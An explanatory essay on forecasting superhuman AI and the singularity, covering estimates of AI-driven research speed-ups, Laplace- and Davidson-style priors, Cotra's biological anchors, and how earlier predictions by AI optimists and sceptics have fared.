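k = 1 + ln 1.7 / ln 10 ≈ 1.23

If capability rose a hundredfold over the same time, k would be only about 1.12. If the true speed-up was also just 1.1, near the bottom of METR's range, k would be about 1.02. Nobody knows which figure to use for capability, since an index of test scores doesn't measure how much more research a model can do. METR's result favours a k above 1, but only if feedback from AI, rather than the people and computers around it, set the pace in both periods.

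### A quarter of the work, or ten times as much?

For overall progress to double, researchers would have to work much faster. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6-fold. On Cotra's assumptions, and if algorithms account for half of all progress, that would raise the overall pace by only about 13%. Cotra now infers a tenfold increase in labour, which would be a dramatic change within months. She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models multiply their output about twelvefold.

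Such reports deserve caution after METR's experience with developers who felt faster but were slower. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found it weak evidence because of the small sample, the way the questions were put and the well-known difficulty of getting accurate answers to them. (METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automated all of it.)

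In September 2026 Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. If these shares reflect how people used to spend their time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To reach Cotra's tenfold speedup, people would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast as they used to. This isn't impossible, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but it is a reason to suspect that ten is too high. The estimate isn't evidence for any particular value of k, because it measures how much research AI has taken over, not how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

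Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Decrypt*'s October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. If AI does more and more of the coding and the pace of progress stays the same, something other than coding is probably limiting it, which favours a k of 1 or less.

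But on 29 November, *The News International* reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October finding is better evidence for the period it covers because it comes from a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement. Both may be true if the effect has only just become large enough to matter. Anthropic and Google also use different indexes and may use AI differently, so the contrast between them doesn't show that either company mismeasured its own progress.

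More fundamentally, these results can't determine k because the equation describes a world in which AI does all the research, while people still do much of it. As AI takes over their work, research effort rises steeply before ideas get much harder to find. Progress therefore speeds up at first whether k is 0.8 or 1.2, and the two cases diverge only later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Even then, forecasters would need to watch several doublings of capability to tell the two cases apart. Once AI does all the research, the fourth doubling would take 50% longer than the first if k = 0.8, and a third less time if k = 1.2.

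## How does a judgement of difficulty become a probability by a date?

Nobody knows how much work superhuman AI still needs, or whether progress will speed up or slow down. A forecaster can still estimate a probability by listing the levels of difficulty that seem possible, giving each one a credence, and working out how likely success by a given year would be at each level. Both claims fit into this calculation. Someone who says "it will happen" puts nearly all their credence on difficulties that people will eventually overcome, while someone who says "it is hard" puts most of theirs on large difficulties. Most published calculations are about AGI, so a forecast of the singularity needs at least one more step.

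### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies Laplace's answer to AGI by counting each year of research as a trial that might have succeeded. Every trial has the same chance of success, p, but nobody knows what p is, and before the first trial every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all those values. After n failures, the chance of m more is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

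m / (n + m + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12%, that AGI will arrive in the next ten years.

Unfortunately, the same rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success and the first ten years 91%. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes should have believed that in 1956. The 91% also depends on an arbitrary choice, since it becomes 99% if each trial lasts a month. (Looking ahead from 2026, the length of a trial hardly matters. Monthly trials give 12.5% for the next decade.)

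Davidson keeps Laplace's method of learning from failure but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, the simplest version of his formula is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, and it gives a probability of 12% for the ten years from 2026. Davidson prefers an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value. The probabilities for the same ten years are then much lower, at 5.6% if N is 100, 2.6% if it is 300 and 0.9% if it is 1,000.

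Davidson chose this range by looking at comparable efforts. Eleven major achievements in science and technology took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he thinks AGI's first-year chance should be below 1 in 130. He considers all of these arguments weak. The eleven achievements, for instance, come from fields that succeeded, so he had to guess how far to correct for fields that failed.

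The formula also shows how little we can learn from a long run of failures. Someone who started at 1/2 would now give next year a chance of 1/72, but someone who started at 1/1000 would have moved only to 1/1070, because a sceptic expected the failures. Seventy years without AGI therefore refutes great optimism but doesn't by itself justify great pessimism. A person can get below 1% for the next decade from this formula only if they had reasons in 1956 to expect AGI to take about a thousand years.

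### When did the effort start, and what counts as effort?

A forecaster also has to decide when the trials began. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, for several starting dates:

| Start of the effort | First-year chance 1/50 | First-year chance 1/300 | First-year chance 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
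| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Each start date has an argument for it. By about 2000, computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable. In the seventeenth century philosophers were trying to represent reasoning with symbols, and people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. But a year in the Bronze Age should not count as much as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. This raised the 0.22% in the middle column to about 3%, so the start date matters much less than it first appears to.

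The unit of effort matters more. Counting calendar years doesn't account for how many people are working on the problem, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research overall. More trials therefore fit into each year, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run, the estimate rose to 15%. He combined the three units, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible to build, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs he found reasonable, the 2036 figure ranged from 1% to 18%.

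### Difficulty spread over orders of magnitude

Growth in effort has an even clearer effect in a model that Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed for one-off problems, such as fusion power or machine superintelligence, whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. He supposes that a problem yields once people have spent a certain amount of effort on it, and not before. Someone who has no idea of the amount might think it as likely to lie between 1 and 10 units as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If people have spent z units without success and the most the problem could need is y, the chance that they succeed by the time the total reaches w is

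ln(w / z) / ln(y / z)

Suppose the range is 1 to 1,000 units and people have spent 10. Doubling the total to 20 gives a probability of ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15%, and raising it from 10 to 50 gives 35%. Only the ratio between future and past effort matters, so the time needed to reach either probability depends on how fast effort grows. The table assumes that the first 10 units took 70 years at a steady rate. It compares continuing at that rate with a boom in which the total doubles every two years.

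| Total effort | Chance of success by then | Time at the steady rate | Time in the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 15% | 70 years | 2 years |
| 50 units | 35% | 280 years | 4.6 years |
| 100 units | 50% | 630 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 units | 100% | 6,930 years | 13.3 years |

A problem that needs a hundred times all the effort spent so far is very hard by any ordinary standard. At the old pace, solving it would take longer than most civilisations have lasted, but in the boom it would take 13 years. So someone can accept the difficulty claim in full and still expect success soon.

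The boom has to last, however. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected growth in computing power to start slowing in about four years. If yearly effort stops growing, each doubling of total effort takes longer than the last, so the chance of success in a given year falls. The model also assumes that money spent quickly buys as much progress as the same money spent slowly, which is doubtful for research whose experiments take months.

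The 100% in the last row comes entirely from the assumption that the problem needs no more than 1,000 units. If it might need up to a million, the chance of success from the first doubling falls from 15% to 6%. Cotton-Barratt discusses an alternative, the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, but the forecaster then has to choose how quickly the probability falls as difficulty rises. A slow but reliable method sometimes sets a natural ceiling. Simulating evolution by brute force might be such a method for AI, although it would need vastly more computing power than anyone has.

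### Easy, hard or impossible?

Many people don't spread their beliefs smoothly over all levels of difficulty. They think instead that either the optimists are right or the sceptics are. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and that it has a 0.1% chance. Twenty years then pass without it. The easy hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the hard one gave it 0.999²⁰, or 98%. The new credence in the easy hypothesis is

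0.36 / (0.36 + 0.98) ≈ 27%

and the hard one gets the other 73%. The chance of AGI in the next ten years falls from 21% to about 11%. After seventy years of failure, the easy hypothesis would be down to 3% and the chance for the next decade to about 2%. Each hypothesis has a constant yearly hazard, but the forecaster's own estimate falls over time, because every year without success is evidence that the problem is hard.

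Past failure may only be evidence that people tried the wrong method. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models a researcher who can't tell whether a failure came from a bad approach or a hard problem, and finds that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. Much of the failure since 1956 came from methods that few people now use. A forecaster who thinks deep learning was a fresh start should give less weight to the decades before it, which has much the same effect as choosing a later start date.

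A third hypothesis, that AGI is impossible, caps the chance of ever succeeding. If the person starts with 10% on impossibility and 45% on each of the others, the cap is 90%. After twenty years of failure, impossibility has risen to 14%, which lowers the cap to 86%. Other evidence, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026, can raise the cap again.

Davidson found that allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible has little effect on near-term forecasts for people who always expected a long wait. With a first-year chance of 1/300, an initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible grows only to 23% by 2020, and including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. But someone who started with a first-year chance of 1/10 would by now be 67% sure that AGI is impossible, since it should have arrived long ago if it could be built. Davidson thinks this increase is implausibly large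 and takes it as a reason to start with less optimism.

### Multiplying the steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided the question into steps instead. Step A is that people build human-level AI within a hundred years. Step B is that those machines rapidly improve themselves until they far surpass us, and step C is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. Each step requires the one before it, so

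P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

He thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. The product then lies between 0.2% and 73%. With more moderate limits of 0.2 to 0.8 for the first two and 0.3 to 0.8 for the third, the product lies between about 1% and 50%.

Nielsen avoided extreme probabilities because they imply knowledge that nobody had. He cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. One reader objected that this reasoning would give a respectable probability to any wild claim we know little about, such as Bertrand Russell's teapot in orbit. Nielsen replied that we know a lot about the teapot. For example, only a few spacecraft have gone to Saturn, and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. By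 the same standard, someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance within a century should be able to point to comparable knowledge.

Another reader objected that the result depends on the choice of steps. Suppose we add a step between B and C, in which the machines take an interest in the physical world. If the new step and the one after it each get 0.2 to 0.9, the range from B to C becomes 0.04 to 0.81 instead of 0.2 to 0.9. Nielsen answered that the new factors must multiply to the old one, so nothing changes. He was right about the mathematics, but the reader had noticed that people don't reliably adjust their estimates this way. A cautious person might give each of ten steps 80%, which sounds generous but leaves only 11% overall. To give the whole chain an even chance, they would have to give each step about 93%.

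People also tend to forget that success at one step is evidence about the others. Imagine that AI is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success at each of five steps, or hard, with a 30% chance at each. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives 8%. But the chance of completing all five is about 30%, nearly all of it from the easy case, because success at the first step makes it more likely that AI is easy and that the other steps will succeed too. A long list of steps can make an event look less likely than it is, especially if the list leaves out alternative routes to the same goal.

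Requiring several steps does not always delay success. Davidson modelled AGI as several independent achievements while keeping its chance over the first hundred years fixed. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two. Early success is less likely when several achievements are needed, so more of the probability falls in the later decades of the hundred years.

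### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, combined several of these ideas in the most influential AI forecast of its time. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She first asked how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, using the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out her six comparisons, or anchors, and the credence she gave to each:

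| Training needs about as much computation as | Arithmetic operations (median) | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain performs while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-like network needs to learn from short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes needs | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-like network needs to learn from medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-like network needs to learn from long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
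| All nervous systems performed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra considered her largest source of uncertainty to be how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. "Short" tasks last from a second to about 17 minutes, and "long" ones from 12 days to 32 years.

She then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap. She assumed that computing prices would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

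Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compares Cotra's results with Davidson's. Cotra's method gave a little over 10% by 2036 and Davidson's gave 8%, but by 2100 the figures were roughly 80% and 20%. Their targets differed somewhat, but the gap arose mainly because Cotra thought the computation needed was probably an amount developers would reach within the century, while Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how far away the goal was.

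Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put it at 60% by 2050. The most important reason she gives in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* is that she now thought automating AI research would be enough to count as transformative, since the resulting systems could help automate everything else. She also found that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. Moving from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds, so she was in effect treating her new evidence as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

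By 2026 Cotra's original date looked much too late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year. She relied largely on one study of image recognition, a task where researchers had already made most of the easy gains. At the frontier, efficiency tripled each year. Together with greater spending and cheaper chips, this meant effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Her middle estimates were about twelve orders of magnitude above the computation used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Crossing that gap takes about 22 years at the slower rate but less than 12 at the faster one.

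Davidson updated the model in 2023 to include AI's help with AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. But she had entered their rate of improvement as a best guess rather than a wide range, so the 8% for 2030 didn't reflect her uncertainty.

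Astral Codex Ten finds this history encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have made the forecast look prescient. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Neither view can be confirmed yet. The growth rates have been measured, but nobody can check the computation requirement until somebody builds AGI, and the corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast.

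### When progress is visible

Laplace's rule counts 2026 as one more failure, even though AI solved long-standing mathematical problems that year. It therefore lowers the chance of AGI in the following year from 1/71 to 1/72. The drop would be the same if AI could still play nothing harder than draughts, because the rule ignores partial progress. Davidson acknowledges that his version does too. He thinks such methods are of little use when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, just as nobody needs them to predict the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date.

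In 2021, evidence about the state of the field mostly counted against early arrival. Davidson noted that if it ruled out AGI before 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. Five years later, forecasters who examine current AI systems usually revise toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 one of the project's lead forecasters moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One reason for the change was METR's new measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

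In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours and stood by a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated within the year. She still thought full automation unlikely, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule it out.

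Extrapolating a visible trend also has problems, because the date depends on the pace and on the endpoint chosen. In its 2025 forecast, Redwood Research assumed that AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once it could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. If the length of task doubled every 170 days, that was four years away. At the pace METR measured in early 2026, the same growth would take only about two and a half years. But nobody has shown that a system that reaches this level can do the rest of a researcher's job. Cotton-Barratt warns that when people split a problem into parts, one part may contain nearly all the difficulty, so rapid progress on the others brings the solution little closer. People who think AI still lacks an essential idea believe this is the situation now.

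A forecaster can combine elapsed time and visible progress in one calculation. Laplace's 12% for the next decade is the same as odds of 10 to 71, and Davidson's central starting point gives 10 to 369. Suppose a forecaster thinks the achievements of 2026 were five times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. Multiplying the odds by five gives 41% from Laplace's starting point and 12% from Davidson's. If the achievements were fifty times as likely, the results are 88% and 58%. The choice between five and fifty therefore matters at least as much as the starting point, and it can't be derived from elapsed time. A forecaster who thinks success in mathematics reflects general reasoning ability will choose a large multiplier, while one who thinks mathematics is a self-contained field will choose a multiplier near one. If the starting point already includes the growth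 in computing power, the forecaster must also avoid counting that growth again as visible progress.

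## How have earlier predictions of both kinds turned out?

Forecasters unsure how much weight to give the achievements of 2026 can also check how earlier forecasters did with the evidence they had. People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and critics have argued for almost as long that the problem is much harder than those people think. The critics were right about the early dates, which passed without human-level AI. But in the past few years, machines have done several things that critics and many AI researchers expected to take decades longer.

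### Any work a man can do, by 1985

Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. According to Fisher and Severini, he also applied his law to thought, which he believed followed a pattern as constant as any law of motion. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, so he was wrong. Even if a singularity came a few years later, his date would have been nearly right only by luck, because he knew nothing of computers.

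AI researchers made similar mistakes about their own field. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes a case study of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped that about ten scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction. The theorem took 39 years if one counts a problem in algebra that a program settled in 1996, or 69 if one counts only the famous results of 2026. Computers eventually did both, but they took about four times as long as Simon predicted, or longer.

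His broader forecast did worse. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and by 1985 they were not close. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was also far off when he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

I. J. Good usually appears on the same list, but he thought only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. If he meant 60%, he gave himself a 40% chance of being wrong, so one miss is weak evidence that he judged badly. Simon gave no probability but worded his prediction confidently, so his miss is stronger evidence of bad judgment.

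### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil is easier to score because he has made many predictions with specific dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted what the world would be like in 2009 and 2019. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to rate 172 of the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings from nine volunteers, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a separate group, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had rated 102 of 108 predictions correct on one count and 127 of 147 on another.

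His predictions for 2019 turned out worse. Slashdot reported that 34 volunteers had assessed 105 of them and rated 24% as true or weakly true and 67% as false or weakly false. Several of the clearest failures concerned virtual reality, so one mistaken assumption may have made many predictions wrong.

These scores are hard to judge. Kurzweil's statements were often specific, so Armstrong thinks even 30% is much better than chance. But some of the predictions were easy. In an example raised by one volunteer, Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and said that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers scored these as two predictions, and the second came true only because nothing had happened. The comparison with Kurzweil's own scores is more informative because it suggests that he overrates his accuracy, so a forecaster should widen Kurzweil's stated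 ranges accordingly. His best-known dates have not yet arrived. They are 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test (holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's) and 2045 for the singularity.

### Dreyfus, Lighthill and Aaronson

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, argued that human skill depends on intuition and bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules, so early successes were little evidence of how much work remained. He was right about the methods of the time, since programs built from handwritten rules stayed brittle for decades. His forecast for computers themselves was much less accurate. He doubted that digital computers could play good chess or handle ordinary language, and they now do both. They handle language by learning from examples, without anyone writing down the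 rules.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British Science Research Council. He found that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers promised, and he blamed "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans, so a method that solves toy problems may be hopeless on real ones. Research funding in Britain fell sharply after his report. Lighthill accurately wrote that the best chess programs played like county club players, but a program beat the world champion 24 years later. Faster searching was enough for chess. In Go, where the possibilities multiply much more quickly, programs succeeded by learning which moves were worth considering.

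The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more careful. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he accepted that the laws of physics allow human-level AI, but said that if forced to guess he would expect "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with possible surprises along the way. His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. He compared the problem to great mathematical ones such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which people eventually solved although nobody could usefully estimate beforehand how far away the solution was.

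Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. He said flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible even five years before they were achieved. The objection is a good one, because if nobody knows how far off AI is, a forecast should cover a wide range of dates, and "centuries or millennia" leaves out the near end. Aaronson's guess hasn't been proved wrong, but it looks much less likely after 2026, when machines solved problems of the kind he had used as his comparison.

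### Tasks that seemed decades away

Predictions about particular tasks are easier to check. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a mostly new group the same questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both sets of answers with events up to 2023. The table gives some of the median predicted dates, with the mathematical results updated to December 2026.

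| Task | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
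| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

As of 2023, the researchers surveyed in 2016 looked like excellent forecasters, having predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Those surveyed in 2022 did badly, as nine milestones came sooner than their median dates, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some, such as the poker milestone, had already been met before the survey. ChatGPT was released three months after the survey and met five more, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

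Alexander suspects that neither group was really forecasting. Both seem to have put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away and very hard ones about fifty, whatever the year. The median date moved three years later between the surveys, about half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept it the same number of years away. Such answers look prescient if progress happens to match them, but foolish if it comes a few years earlier or later.

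The largest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, above the best student's 90. That was about 25 years earlier than researchers had expected in 2016, and the theorems came forty years early. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would not cope with unfamiliar sequences proved wrong within weeks. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But the researchers' forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds were too optimistic. They were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2.

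### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Collections of famous predictions leave out most of the people who made one. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a systematic literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the stated year if someone gave it a 50% chance.

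The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or so, but many predictions put AI about the same number of years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

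Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts did no better than anyone else, which people still repeat, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert judgement, and they agree that this was an error. Kurzweil, Good and at least three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, so the study was partly comparing predictions by the same people.

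Armstrong sorted the predictions again by occupation and found that 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. These differences don't show which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates haven't arrived. The samples are also small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Those made since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

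The clustering survives these corrections in a weaker form, but it need not mean that people are fooling themselves. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving every year will always give the same distance. A median of twenty years corresponds to a hazard of about 3.4% a year, because

1 − 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.034

A forecaster who always assumes the same yearly chance of success never learns from failure. If that chance had been 3.4% since 1956, the probability of seventy years without success would have been 0.5^3.5, or about 9%. This suggests that the true yearly chance was lower for most of that time, but it doesn't rule out 3.4%. It is also weak evidence about whether the chance has risen recently.

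Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why predicted dates are so unreliable has held up better than their comparison of experts. People predict well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, which nobody predicting AGI gets. People can also estimate "grind" (steady work along a known route) more easily than insight. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and suggested its age hinted that it probably wasn't close to being solved, but a proof came 14 years later.

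### How accurate are forecasts of other technologies?

Poor forecasts of AI might only reflect how hard it is to forecast any technology. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate the forecasts, and it judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, puts the figure at about 45%. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. If Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener correctly, they were very overconfident, because they had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list.

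Two more studies appeared in 2018, with very different results. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army rated how far each forecast had come true, and their scores averaged 76%. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Only 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, and 37% of those about technology did.

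Much of the gap comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti asked whether a tested system existed anywhere in the world by the forecast date, and they gave partial credit. Mullins required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of its date. If a 1996 forecast said a weapon would exist by 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success. Mullins would count it as a failure because the weapon appeared before the accepted range of about 2013 to 2027.

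The studies also treated vague predictions differently. Kott and Perconti discarded statements such as "growing role of information". They rewrote hedged forecasts ("possible, if research succeeds") as flat ones, which made some forecasters look more confident than they were. Mullins's team wrote a lexicon so that everyone would interpret loose wording the same way, and recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed. About four in ten needed at least a moderate amount. Some old forecasts were too vague for any such procedure. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

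Two findings are relevant to AI. Kott and Perconti's forecasters scored 87% on technologies for gathering and processing information but 65% on those with physical effects, and Albright had found a similar gap. This fits the surveys of AI researchers, who underestimated how hard laundry would be for AI. In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trend analysis scored 48%, against 16% for expert judgement. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the 16% may reflect that report more than expert judgement in general.

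Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early. This comparison leaves out the worst cases of optimism, because events that never happened have no date to compare, so it gives less support to people who expect AI soon than it seems to. Hit rates leave out the opposite kind of error, technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. *Welcome to the Future*, a blog post about the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, quotes his example of X-rays, which nobody had imagined.

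### Clarke's rule and famous mistakes

Clarke proposed in 1962 that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. This rule seems to favour the optimists, and there are striking examples of mistaken pessimism. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called talk of power from atoms "moonshine", and a reactor was running nine years later. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

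The closest thing to a systematic test of the rule gives it little support. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were neither significantly more nor less accurate than predictions of change, and technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. Wise wasn't testing eminent scientists, and "this will not change" is a milder claim than "this is impossible". Still, if sceptics were usually wrong, we would expect some sign of it in his results.

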